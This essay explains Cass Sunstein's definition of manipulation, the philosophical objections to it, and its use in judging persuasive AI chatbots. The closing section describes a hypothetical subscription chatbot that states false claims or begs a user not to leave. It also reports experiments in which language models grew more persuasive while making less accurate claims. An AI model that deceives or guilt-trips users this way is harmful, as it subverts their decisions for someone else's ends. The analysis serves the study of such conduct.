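# Sunstein's Definition of Manipulation and Its Use in Judging AI Persuasion

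## What Sunstein's definition says and how it sorts cases

In ordinary speech, manipulation means influencing people by something other than force or honest argument. A salesman can manipulate a customer by playing on her loneliness, without threatening or lying to her. Philosophers have proposed many definitions, and the choice among them matters in practice now that companies run chatbots that can talk people into things and software that decides what each person sees online. Writers on AI often cite a definition by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which an influence is manipulative if it does not leave people enough room to think a choice through.

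Sunstein, a professor at Harvard, is best known for *Nudge* (2008), which he wrote with the economist Richard Thaler. He explained in *Misconceptions about nudges* (2018) that a nudge steers people in some direction but leaves them free to go their own way. Reminders, warnings, GPS directions and automatic enrolment in a savings plan are all nudges, provided people can ignore them or opt out. Taxes and fines are not nudges. Critics such as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that officials who nudge are manipulating citizens for their own good, and answering that objection requires an account of what manipulation is.

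Sunstein published one in 2016, twice, under the same title. Sunstein's article *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) came out in the *Journal of Marketing Behavior*, and Sunstein's chapter of that name (2016) formed part of the book *The Ethics of Influence*. Sunstein's draft of *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) sets out the argument at length. In the book's words, which Frantz (2017) quotes in *Cass Sunstein*, a review, manipulation "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation", where "their" refers to the people whose choices are at stake. The article's abstract has "reflective and deliberative choice" instead, and nothing seems to hang on the difference. (Sunstein has since offered a new definition in *Manipulation*, a book of 2025.)

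### The parts of the definition

Sunstein's definition covers only intentional efforts to influence choices. Taking a friend to lunch to cheer them up makes no appeal to reasoning, but Sunstein does not call it manipulation unless the host is also trying to sway a decision. Some efforts to change behaviour are not manipulation either, such as warning a driver of an imminent crash or reminding a customer of an unpaid bill. These are close to rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by giving facts and reasons that the person can assess.

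Sunstein never distinguishes between the verbs "engage" and "appeal". Whether a message appeals to deliberation depends on its content, in particular on whether it offers anything to weigh, but it engages deliberation only if the audience actually deliberates. The second verb matters for one of his recurring examples, the frightening photographs of diseased smokers that governments put on cigarette packets. The photographs are designed to provoke a visceral response, but Sunstein treats whether they manipulate as partly an empirical question. If a large part of the population understands the risks better after seeing them, he thinks there is a good argument that they do not.

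To avoid being manipulative, an influence has to engage people's capacity for reflective deliberation, meaning their ability to consciously weigh the reasons for and against a choice by their own standards. Sunstein allows that emotions may themselves be judgments of value and that unconscious processing lies behind many decisions. He objects to people who move others without prompting much thought about the values at stake. His view is one of the bypass accounts, which define manipulation as influence that goes around or undermines the target's reasoning. The political theorist T. M. Wilkinson, whom he quotes, speaks of influence that "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities", and the philosopher Joseph Raz of influence that perverts the way a person reaches decisions. Sunstein thinks such verbs need explaining, and he reads them as pointing to a shortfall in the degree or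 kind of deliberation. In 2018 he used a looser shorthand, reporting a general convergence on the view that manipulation "subverts people's capacity for rational deliberation" and citing himself among those who hold it. Subverting a capacity is more than leaving it under-used, so anyone who uses the 2018 phrase is adopting a narrower definition.

The most important word in the definition is "sufficiently". Sunstein rejects as far too broad a simpler definition that omits it, under which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not engage or appeal to deliberation. A friend might describe an option in its best light and in a cheerful voice, a transport department might use graphic scenes to stop people texting at the wheel, and a politician might argue for same-sex marriage by evoking the lives of same-sex couples. Whether any of them appeals to deliberation is debatable, but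 even someone who decided that they do not would hesitate to call them manipulators. With "sufficiently" included, the test is whether the influence engaged deliberation enough for the choice at hand. The word also suggests that someone has tricked people, or at least has not given their judgment an adequate chance to work.

The amount of reflection required varies. A driver who slows down at a deer-crossing sign on a remote road has barely reflected, yet Sunstein counts the sign as clearly not manipulative. He counts a vivid sales pitch for a particular mortgage as borderline. He gives no threshold and thinks it proper to leave the matter open. As a result, two people can agree on every fact about an advertisement, including its effect on those who saw it, and still disagree about whether it manipulated them. The condition does not, however, depend on whether the act is justified. Police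 officers who play on a kidnapper's fears to free a hostage are manipulating the kidnapper, but they are right to do so.

Manipulation comes in degrees because deliberation can fall short by a little or a lot, hence the "shades" in the title. An attempt to bypass deliberation altogether is at one extreme. Sunstein opens both the article and the chapter with a much milder case, a scene from the television series *Mad Men*. The advertising man Don Draper shows Kodak's executives photographs of a happy family on their new slide projector, calls the device a time machine, and wins the account. Sunstein's excerpt *Mad Men and Manipulation* (2016) presents the pitch as evidence that manipulation can occur without lies or deception in their standard forms. The pitch works by tying a product to nostalgia, and Sunstein regards this sort of manipulation as modest and fairly benign.

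The standard is objective, in that it depends on whether the influence in fact sufficiently engaged the chooser's deliberation, whatever the chooser believes. Sunstein makes this point while discussing a rival definition from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, on which a manipulator influences a person's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals, in ways that are typically or probably not in the person's self-interest. He likes the idea of falling short of ideals and thinks it captures the same thing as "sufficiently" in his own definition. He objects to the clause about self-interest because a dealer can manipulate a customer into buying a car that the customer ends up loving.

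Sunstein also offers a rough practical test. He writes that the distinguishing mark of manipulation is often "a justified sense of ex post betrayal". People feel used once they learn the full context, and ask why nobody let them decide for themselves. In this respect he treats manipulation as a lighter version of deceit. The test fits an objective standard only because the sense of betrayal must be "justified". A buyer can resent a fair sales talk without having been manipulated, and can also be manipulated without ever learning the truth and feeling betrayed.

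Part of Sunstein's argument uses the terms System 1 and System 2, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized. System 1 is shorthand for fast, automatic thinking, as when someone recoils from a loud noise or eats a brownie on impulse. System 2 is slow, effortful thinking, as when someone considers whether the noise is a cause for concern. Manipulators often target System 1 and try to keep System 2 from getting involved. Sunstein puts limited weight on this distinction because he considers it a simplifying heuristic, and he observes that people use the word "manipulation" competently without any theory of the mind. Appealing to System 1 is also not enough for manipulation, since a friend's cheerful voice does that too; System 2 must also be tricked, undermined or too little involved. Sunstein concedes that this condition may miss some cases. Some judgments, such as an immediate attraction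 to a food or a person, are properly automatic, and trying to change them through vivid associations might be manipulative even though they never called for deliberation. He sets that possibility aside.

### Five cases

Subliminal advertising and involuntary hypnosis are clear cases of manipulation. Subliminal advertising flashes a message too briefly for anyone to notice, so any effect it has on a decision bypasses deliberation entirely. Almost nobody defends either practice, and Sunstein is interested in whether they help explain more familiar ones.

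Suppose health officials encourage people to take a precaution by announcing that without it "your chances of death from heart disease will triple". Suppose the announcement is true, but the risk for the people who hear it would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, an increase of 0.002 percentage points. People who would shrug at those figures are alarmed by the word "triple". Sunstein grants that nobody can describe a risk without framing it somehow. Still, he thinks it reasonable to see this choice of frame as an effort to frighten people, possibly one aimed specifically at System 1, and so as mild manipulation. The arithmetic supports him, because people need to know the size of the risk to decide sensibly, and they can't work it out from a ratio. A rise from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10 is also a tripling. He adds that the tactic may be justified if it saves lives across a large population.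 In a country of 100 million people, an extra risk of 2 in 100,000 for everyone comes to 2,000 deaths.

Sunstein judges loss framing more leniently. People tend to feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, so an energy campaign may do better by telling households what they lose without insulation than what they would gain with it. Sunstein admits that the answer is not obvious but leans towards "not manipulation", because people who hear the loss frame can still fully assess the overall effects. The information itself again provides a reason, though he does not give it. A household told that it loses $300 a year without insulation can infer that it would gain $300 with it, whereas nobody can work out a base rate from a ratio alone.

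He then describes American banks that, after a new Federal Reserve rule, urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, a costly service. He does call this manipulation, citing the evident effort to cause alarm, the banks' self-interest and the surrounding context. Citing self-interest is odd given his objection to Barnhill, because in his view who benefits affects how bad manipulation is, not whether an act is manipulation. The context is a better reason, since "protection" is a soothing name for an expensive loan, and a customer who takes the name at face value is not weighing the cost.

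Truthful statements about what other people do are a third kind of official message. Telling taxpayers that most of their neighbours pay on time raises compliance, and an official may choose the wording because it has the largest effect. If such messages worked only on the automatic system, Sunstein says, some people might reasonably call them manipulative. But people can also use what others do in reflective deliberation, as when they take a crowded restaurant as a sign of good food. It is therefore a stretch to call these messages manipulative so long as the official tells the truth.

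Default rules settle what happens when people do nothing: whether an employee is in the pension plan, whether a household gets green electricity, whether the printer uses both sides of the page. They stick partly because people take them as advice, and to that extent they give people information to weigh. They also stick through inertia, and there Sunstein acknowledges that the official is exploiting System 1. He still concludes that default rules are not manipulative, provided that officials hide nothing. Opt-in rules benefit from inertia just as opt-out rules do, so objecting to the use of inertia would condemn every default, and defaults are unavoidable. People also reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy. The fact that defaults are unavoidable justifies having them, but it is a weaker defense of an official who chooses a particular default and counts on nobody noticing. Sunstein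 cites studies that help answer this concern. Telling people about a default and the reason for it generally did not weaken its effect, which would be surprising if defaults worked by going unnoticed.

People react differently to the same message, which complicates all the cases. Sunstein observes in a footnote that an advertisement may manipulate some people, because it affects essentially only their System 1, but not others, because it prompts them to think a good deal. A statistician who hears "triple," for example, will ask what the starting figure was. Strictly, then, the definition applies to a message and a particular person, and calling an advertisement manipulative without qualification is a claim about its usual audience. Sunstein suggests testing representative samples of the public, and expects the variety of reactions to create difficulties for regulators.

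### Why manipulation is wrong, when it is

None of these verdicts is a condemnation. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to seven commentaries on the article, Sunstein (2016) insisted on separating what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might still be justified. The separation is necessary because the definition is so broad. It plausibly covers a father who invokes his years of sacrifice to get a grown child to visit, and car advertisements full of glamorous couples. Sunstein thinks it would be "a bit inhuman" to try to eliminate all this.

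One objection to manipulation concerns autonomy and dignity. A manipulator makes people instruments of someone else's will and treats competent adults as children or puppets. Sunstein imagines a person who has read the best psychology on social influence and decides to use it to get friends to do certain things. Even if the friends weren't harmed, that person would be treating them as tools, which is incompatible with friendship. What is acceptable depends largely on role. A job applicant may use what psychology teaches about being likeable, within limits, because everyone understands what an interview is for. The same goes for advertisements and election campaigns. Governments face much stricter norms when dealing with their citizens.

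The other objection concerns welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Sunstein derives it from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who were arguing mainly against coercion. Mill held that ordinary people know their own circumstances far better than any outsider can, so when society overrules them, it acts on general presumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the individual. Hayek stressed how little any planner knows of what individuals collectively know. Sunstein argues that manipulators likewise interfere with how people work out what is good for them, usually without knowing what those people know. Manipulation also suggests another motive, because someone who had the chooser's interests at heart could normally just explain, though it can have an innocent explanation, such as an emergency or a patient too ill to reason.

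The welfare objection to manipulation, unlike the dignity objection, can cease to apply. Sunstein asks the reader to imagine a manipulator who is benign, knows everything relevant and makes no mistakes, a kind of idealised parent. If only welfare matters, people should welcome this manipulator, though any distress they feel on finding out counts against it. He concludes that for a welfarist the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb. It works well because real manipulators are seldom benign or well informed, but it can give the wrong answer when one is. Someone who still objects to the idealised parent is presumably concerned about dignity in a way that does not reduce to welfare. In his reply to the commentators, Sunstein leaves open whether dignity is part of welfare or a separate value, but he holds that nobody can understand manipulation while ignoring dignity.

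Two conditions strengthen the ethical objection: the manipulator's aims are selfish or venal, and the manipulation succeeds in subverting or bypassing deliberation. Where both hold, Sunstein sees good reason for an ethical taboo and perhaps for legal limits. A four-way classification in the draft combines the degree of manipulation with the character of the manipulator:

| | Benign and informed | Malign or uninformed |
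|---|---|---|
| **Not highly manipulative** | Acceptable for welfare; perhaps acceptable for autonomy and dignity | Unacceptable |
| **Highly manipulative** | Acceptable for welfare; objectionable for autonomy and dignity | Highly unacceptable |

A manipulator needs adequate knowledge as well as good intentions to belong in the left-hand column, which is Hayek's point again. The upper right-hand cell is harder to reconcile with Sunstein's tolerance of ordinary advertising, since a car company does not act out of benevolence. Presumably "malign" requires more than wanting to make a sale. Sunstein also argues that buyers lose little to a manipulative advertisement in a market with working competition, though he doubts that all markets work that well.

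### Consent and transparency

Consent can remove the objection to manipulation. Sunstein's example is an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. If she manipulates him, her actions still meet the definition, but they respect his autonomy because he authorised them on reflection. His own judgment that he will be better off also supports them on grounds of welfare. Consent may be implicit if the manipulator has good reason to infer it, but the justification weakens as the inference becomes less reliable. A legislative majority's support for manipulation does not replace individual consent, because the objection belongs to the people being manipulated.

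Some philosophers hold a covert-influence account, on which manipulation is influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. Sunstein agrees that manipulators often hide what they are doing, and that people can fairly object when they do, but he does not make hiding part of the definition. In some cases the concealment is the manipulation. A parent who promises a small child a toy giraffe from Santa Claus loses all leverage once the child learns who buys the presents. In other cases disclosure changes little. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet frightens smokers even though it is in full view and may have gone through a period of public comment. Sunstein concludes that even justified manipulation should usually be open, with exceptions such as manipulating kidnappers, or perhaps addicts whom only a hidden strategy could save, and that openness is not enough to justify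 it. If a cinema chain announced that its previews would contain subliminal advertisements, the audience could still object, because knowing that the messages are there does not enable anyone to weigh them.

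## Objections to the definition and Sunstein's replies

The *Journal of Marketing Behavior* published seven commentaries on Sunstein's article, and philosophers had criticized bypass accounts before he wrote it. Most of the objections are counterexamples, involving either people who deliberate thoroughly and still seem manipulated or influences that barely engage deliberation and still seem harmless.

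### Responses that need no deliberation

Barnhill pointed out in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think* (2016) that sensible people deliberate about some things and not others. They like a drink because it tastes good and comes in a pretty bottle, without needing to reflect on its virtues. Barnhill objects that someone can manipulate a response of this kind by giving it "bad inputs". Suppose a supermarket pipes the smell of fresh baking over a shelf of day-old bread. Shoppers who reach for a loaf are responding to a smell in the ordinary way, and nobody expects them to reason about it. The shop has tampered with what they respond to without interfering with their deliberation.

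If choosing a loaf requires no deliberation, the smell can't leave customers with too little of it, so the supermarket hasn't manipulated them under Sunstein's definition. He could reply that even a loaf deserves a moment's thought, which the smell discourages. But the smell from a real bakery discourages thought just as much. The two shops differ only in whether the smell is misleading, and that difference doesn't matter under the definition.

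Sunstein had already acknowledged this problem in the footnote where he sets such cases aside. He credits Barnhill with raising the point and admits that these cases suggest his definition "does not exhaust the category of manipulation". He returned to "properly nondeliberative decisions" in the 2025 book.

Barnhill's own definition easily covers the supermarket, since a desire that depends on a fake smell falls short of an ideal for desires. Sunstein objected that this definition leaves out manipulation that benefits its target, and gave the example of the customer who ends up loving the car. But one good purchase does not refute the definition, because Barnhill requires only that the shortfall be of a kind "typically" or "likely" against the person's interest. Influence that reliably helps its target is harder for Barnhill to include. A husband who exaggerates his wife's symptoms to get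 her to a doctor may well be manipulating her, though in the circumstances the exaggeration will probably do her good.

To fix the definition, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2016) proposed that Sunstein distinguish good reflection, which is actively open-minded and serves the decision maker's goals, from bad. He argued that manipulation is designed to prevent good reflection or the choice it would have produced. The second half of this definition addresses the stale bread example. Shoppers had no duty to reflect, but many would not have bought the loaf if they had known the facts and reflected on them.

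### Victims who reason well

The philosopher Moti Gorin argued against all bypass accounts of manipulation in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), a year before Sunstein's draft appeared. On these accounts, manipulation must either bypass or subvert the victim's rational capacities, which Gorin defines as the abilities to draw sound inferences, weigh options by one's own values, adjust to new information and act on the result. He goes through different readings of this claim and looks for a case of manipulation that each one misses.

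Gorin describes a case he calls Election, in which a presidential candidate named Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at every public appearance. He depends on his audience's reasoning, because the voters have to infer that he is like them and that this is a reason to vote for him. Gorin concludes that manipulation need not bypass reasoning, though he allows that Jones may still be subverting it, since the voters would probably choose differently if they knew more about Jones.

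The Lucrative Suicide case is meant to rule out that reply. Jacques has concluded after long reflection that only God gives life meaning, and that he would have no reason to live if life had no meaning. His cousin James stands to inherit his money. James finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James does not stir up panic or exploit a cognitive bias, and Jacques's conclusion follows from what he believes and values.

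One might object that Jacques reasoned from a terrible premise, and that rational capacities are supposed to lead people to do what they have good reason to do. Gorin replies with a case in which those capacities work as they should. Someone plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months' time and first builds trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and true statements that are easy to check, but has to leave the country before telling the lie. The friend had good reasons to trust the schemer and responded to them, yet after finding the schemer's diary would reasonably conclude that the advice had been manipulation all along. Gorin explains that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is a good one, and that good reasons often work very well.

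Sunstein can answer some of these objections by pointing to the word "sufficiently" in his definition. He expects persuaders to present their facts and reasons fairly, so he can say that voters with a false picture of Jones had no adequate chance to judge him, however carefully they thought. On that reading, sufficiency depends on the quality of the facts and reasons people have as well as on how much they think, and the two-month plot is manipulative too. Gorin argues that the friend had no reason for distrust, because the lie never came. But the friend had to decide whether to trust the schemer while the plan was still in place, and would certainly have wanted to know about it.

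Lucrative Suicide is harder for Sunstein to answer. James need not say anything false, and Jacques deliberates about as thoroughly as anyone could. If Jacques had known James's motive, he might have searched harder for counterarguments, but the arguments he accepted would have been no weaker. Sunstein could reply that James is wicked but not a manipulator, since a philosophy teacher might have presented the same arguments with the same outcome and nobody would call that manipulation. But James does seem to be a manipulator, and he differs from the teacher in his aim, which Sunstein treats as bearing on how bad manipulation is rather than on whether it occurred. Sunstein's own rough test also supports Gorin, because Jacques would have been entirely justified in feeling betrayed if he had survived and learned his cousin's motive.

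The legal scholar Eric Posner (2016) gives the manipulator's advantage a more central role. His commentary uses a definition in which manipulators control or play upon people by artful, unfair or insidious means, "especially to one's own advantage". In his typical case, the manipulator notices that the other party to a transaction has made a mistaken assumption and doesn't correct it. James fits this description well if it is extended beyond transactions, since he saw a mistake in Jacques's view of life and stood to profit from it. Posner also holds that common-law courts and regulators have always regarded manipulation as wrongful, as an indirect form of fraud. This is hard to reconcile with Sunstein's view that the law rarely polices manipulation, though they may disagree more about how much the word covers than about the law.

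### How much deliberation is enough

The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), raises a dilemma for any definition based on bypassing reason. He imagines that Irving, having failed to persuade Tonya by argument, might charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, or lead her to doubt her own judgment. If "bypassing" reason means producing behavior without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, none of these methods bypasses Tonya's reason, because she is still thinking about what to do.

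If manipulation requires only that something non-rational enter a person's deliberation, far too much counts as manipulation. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask others to imagine being on the receiving end, which works partly through feeling. Someone who dresses up for a job interview makes an impression that has little to do with how they usually look or behave. Broadening the idea of reason to include some appeals to emotion would still leave open which appeals are manipulative, which was the original question.

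Sunstein added "sufficiently" because he noticed the second half of this dilemma. With it, he can say that Irving leaves Tonya some room to deliberate, but too little, and that the well-dressed applicant leaves the employer plenty. This solves the problem only if people can tell how much is enough without first deciding what is manipulative, which they sometimes can. For instance, a researcher could check whether people who heard that a risk would "triple" have any idea how large the risk is. Sunstein's remark that choosers should assess costs and benefits "on the chooser's own terms" also helps, because it rules out counting deliberation as insufficient merely because it led to a foolish choice.

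Emotional appeals are harder to classify under the definition. In one of Sunstein's examples, a father invokes his sacrifices to get a grown child to visit. A mother might similarly ask her child to imagine being the one left out of a game. Both parents provoke a feeling and leave time to think, and the grown child may well think for longer. If only the father is manipulating, the likely reason is that he asks for more guilt than a missed visit deserves, whereas sympathy for a child left out of a game is about right. Measuring deliberation can't show whether an emotion is appropriate to the situation, so in cases like these the sufficiency condition mostly restates the problem.

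The psychologist Eldar Shafir, in *Manipulated as a Way of Life* (2015), questions whether there is any normal level of deliberation to compare with. He cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. When people imagine themselves $300 richer, most prefer a further $100 for certain to an even chance of $200 or nothing. When they imagine themselves $500 richer, most prefer an even chance of losing $200 or nothing to losing $100 for certain. Both problems offer the same choice, between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. Shafir also describes a South African lender that varied its letters to clients. A picture of a smiling woman attracted as many extra male borrowers as cutting the monthly interest rate by 4.5 percentage points. Because choices shift so easily, he asks what a manipulation-free choice would look like, and he concludes that well-meaning people should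 be more willing to manipulate for the good.

Sunstein objects only to people who exploit such effects, and an analogy from Noggle supports him. Passengers on a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a job rival out of the closing doors. Shafir's evidence therefore does not justify deliberate manipulation, though it does make "sufficiently" harder to apply. If no choice is free of such effects, the standard has to be less strict than undisturbed deliberation, and closer to Sunstein's looser phrase, "a fair chance to make a decision on their own".

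### Nagging and guilt trips

Much everyday manipulation happens in the open. A teenager who nags for a new phone, for example, doesn't hide the nagging or its purpose. A parent who gives in to get some peace has reasoned quite well, because the teenager made refusing unpleasant and the parent took that into account. But the parent hasn't decided whether the teenager ought to have a phone. Sunstein can say that the parent didn't deliberate enough about that question, but the same is true of an employee who works on Saturdays because the boss threatens dismissal, and Sunstein calls that coercion. An account that defines manipulation as bypassing deliberation therefore needs another way to distinguish manipulative pressure from coercive pressure.

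Under a covert-influence account, nagging is not manipulation. The best-known such account, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019), defines manipulation as "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Persuasion appeals openly to that power and coercion takes away acceptable options, whereas manipulators exploit people's weaknesses to steer them towards the manipulators' own ends, with or without causing false beliefs. The definition suits the online practices the paper discusses. For example, Uber told drivers who tried to log off that they were $10 short of making $330. A driver can read that message without noticing why the arbitrary target is so hard to abandon.

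People notice when they are being nagged. Some philosophers have suggested that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the nagging teenager's intention is plain, and so is that of adolescents who press a friend to smoke. Defenders of the covert-influence account could classify these cases as mild coercion and accept that this conflicts with ordinary usage. The conflict is tolerable in a theory of online influence, where so much is hidden, but more serious in a general definition.

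Trickery accounts define manipulation as tricking people into faulty beliefs, desires, emotions or reasons. Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. The father's guilt trip is then a clear case because the guilt does not suit the situation, a reason that a measure of deliberation could not supply. Gorin objected that Noggle overlooks people who manipulate others into doing what the manipulator sincerely thinks best. Noggle seems able to answer this, since a husband can induce an exaggerated fear to bring about a sensible visit to the doctor.

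Nagging remains a problem for Noggle, because a parent worn down by a teenager's requests for a phone need not believe anything false or feel an inappropriate emotion. In 2025 he widened his theory to cover it. He now argues that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment, and that this is a mistake just as a false belief is. This fits a parent who thinks buying the phone is a bad idea but gives in, but not one who calmly decides that quiet is worth the money. It would be strange if the teenager had manipulated only the first parent. Other philosophers, beginning with Joel Rudinow in 1978, define manipulation as either deception or playing on a weakness. That definition covers more cases but doesn't explain why people use one word for both.

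### The 2016 reply and the 2025 restatement

In his reply to his commentators, Sunstein separated the definition of manipulation from its ethics, which answers some of these objections. He can say that Posner's point about fraud and Barnhill's self-interest clause explain what usually makes manipulation bad, and that Shafir's argument for benevolent manipulation is about when it is justified. The separation doesn't answer the stale bread and Jacques cases, which are about what manipulation is.

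By 2025 Sunstein had changed the definition. In the abstract of *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". In a 2026 interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, he called it "a form of trickery that fails to treat people with respect" as capable of such choice. Both versions drop the word "sufficiently" and refer to respect instead. Only the interview version makes trickery part of the definition; in the abstract, trickery and covert influence are features of many cases.

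The change helps with several of the counterexamples. Unlike the real bakery, the supermarket with the fake smell is playing a trick, regardless of what shoppers think about. James arguably fails to respect his cousin Jacques, however fully he engages him, because he is using Jacques's reasoning to get him killed. Trickery also separates manipulation from coercion. A robber who demands money at gunpoint doesn't respect anyone's choices, but as Sunstein observes, coercion is usually blunt and nobody is fooled.

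Some of these changes make the definition less clear. Researchers can use a survey to find out whether people understood a risk, but not whether the person who described it respected them. The new wording also ties what manipulation is more closely to what is wrong with it. Sunstein still wants to define manipulation before judging it, but he says that his preferred definitions "embed something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong".

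The definition's larger omission is open pressure, as Sunstein's own example in the interview shows. Asked for a definition, he first told his interviewer that he had worked on the book for 15 years, that he would be terribly dispirited if people disliked it, and that he had two children and two dogs and didn't know how he would cope. "That was an act of manipulation right there," he said, and then gave the definition that begins with trickery. If the distress is exaggerated, the listener is tricked into feeling guiltier than the facts warrant. But if an author really would be crushed and says so accurately, the listener is under the same pressure without being tricked. Sunstein explained that his speech was wrong because it fails to respect people's capacity to make their own choices. That explanation doesn't depend on trickery, so it applies equally to the honest author.

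Sunstein seems to want to keep such cases. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, he again defines manipulation as trickery, but he also describes "manipulation by peer pressure", as when people accept a drink because refusing would mark them as no fun. These people may understand exactly what is happening to them. The summary of the book's closing chapter, *Epilogue* (2025), is more careful and connects trickery only with some of the worse cases. The broader wording in *Defining Manipulation* therefore better reflects his considered view.

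In his 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that a single definition can "exhaust the territory". He offers two quite different accounts in separate chapters, and says that the definitions in the first are meant to capture "a set of important cases". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry accordingly groups him with philosophers who are skeptical about a precise definition but think that practical work can go ahead without one. Sunstein's practical aim is a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and an approximate definition may be enough for that. Counterexamples like nagging do less damage to an approximate definition, but such a definition also supports fewer conclusions. Showing that an influence fits it gives good grounds for calling the influence manipulative, but an influence that doesn't fit may still be manipulative.

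## Chatbots that persuade

Sunstein's definition applies to a chatbot that talks someone into a purchase or a political opinion in the same way it applies to a salesman. The test is whether the person got enough of a chance to think it through. The definition covers only intentional influence, but in the cases studied so far, a company or an experimenter has usually intended the influence.

### How AI researchers define manipulation

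El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed an early pair of definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call an AI system's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by giving them "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". They call it manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" people's decision-making.

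They started from the covert-influence account of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, which they quote, and Daniel Susser was one of their co-authors. Yet their definition requires neither secrecy nor intention. The output only has to be likely to have its effect, so an evaluator can apply the definition to a text without establishing any intent behind it. They cite Sunstein for a separate point, that manipulation can lead to harmful outcomes. Their definition has no counterpart to his word "sufficiently".

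A later paper from Google DeepMind comes closer to Sunstein's language. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) write that rational persuasion "allows the target to engage in reflective deliberation", while manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens the capacity to reason. They credit other philosophers for this distinction and cite Sunstein's 2025 book only where they distinguish manipulation from coercion and nudging. Their definition matters in practice because Google used the same method to produce the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, a public document released with the model.

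Other researchers still define manipulation by its covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective the user doesn't know about.

### Three ways to keep a subscriber

Suppose a woman tells a language-learning app that she is about to cancel, and the company has set up its chatbot to keep her.

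The chatbot might reply with relevant facts: she has finished 14 lessons this month, an annual plan would halve the price, and she can pause her account for free. Under Sunstein's definition this is not manipulation, because she can weigh each fact against the cost. The company's profit motive doesn't change that. But the chatbot must also select the facts fairly. If the company offers a free version with the same lessons and the chatbot leaves that out, she lacks the fact she most needs, even though everything it told her is true.

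Now suppose the chatbot sends her twenty plausible claims, many of them false, such as that learners who stop lose half their vocabulary in a month, that rival apps cost twice as much, and that the price is about to rise. She may think harder about these than she would have about the accurate facts, comparing prices and doing sums. But she is reasoning from false information, so even sound reasoning leads her to the decision the company wants. This is deceit, and it should also count as manipulation. Under Sunstein's definition, it does only if "sufficiently" covers the quality of the information as well as the amount of thought. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition covers it directly, since the chatbot misrepresents information. The number of claims adds to the harm, because she won't check all twenty before replying, though she might have checked one.

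Finally, the chatbot might tell her that it will be lonely without her and beg her not to go. This is the clearest case of manipulation. The plea gives her no reason to think the lessons are worth the money, and unless the chatbot can be lonely, any guilt it provokes is unwarranted. Even if she laughs and cancels, the chatbot has still tried to bypass her judgment.

Smith and colleagues' definition would classify these messages differently, based only on whether she knows the chatbot's purpose. If the app introduces the chatbot as a "retention assistant", even the guilt-laden plea is not manipulative, because its objective is no secret. If she thinks it is a neutral adviser, the accurate facts are manipulative. There is some merit in calling the facts manipulative, but saying the plea is not manipulative seems wrong.

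### Persuasion by volume

The largest experiments on persuasive chatbots suggest that the chatbots win people over mainly with factual claims, some true and some false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

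The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasive strategies. An instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

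A second AI system, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the 466,769 claims accurate. Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When told to rely on information, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may not have been what made the models more persuasive, since a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than the same model under the ordinary information instruction. But this was a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

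In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had since trained against it.

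Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. This is like the second subscription message on a large scale, although nobody needed to intend the falsehoods.

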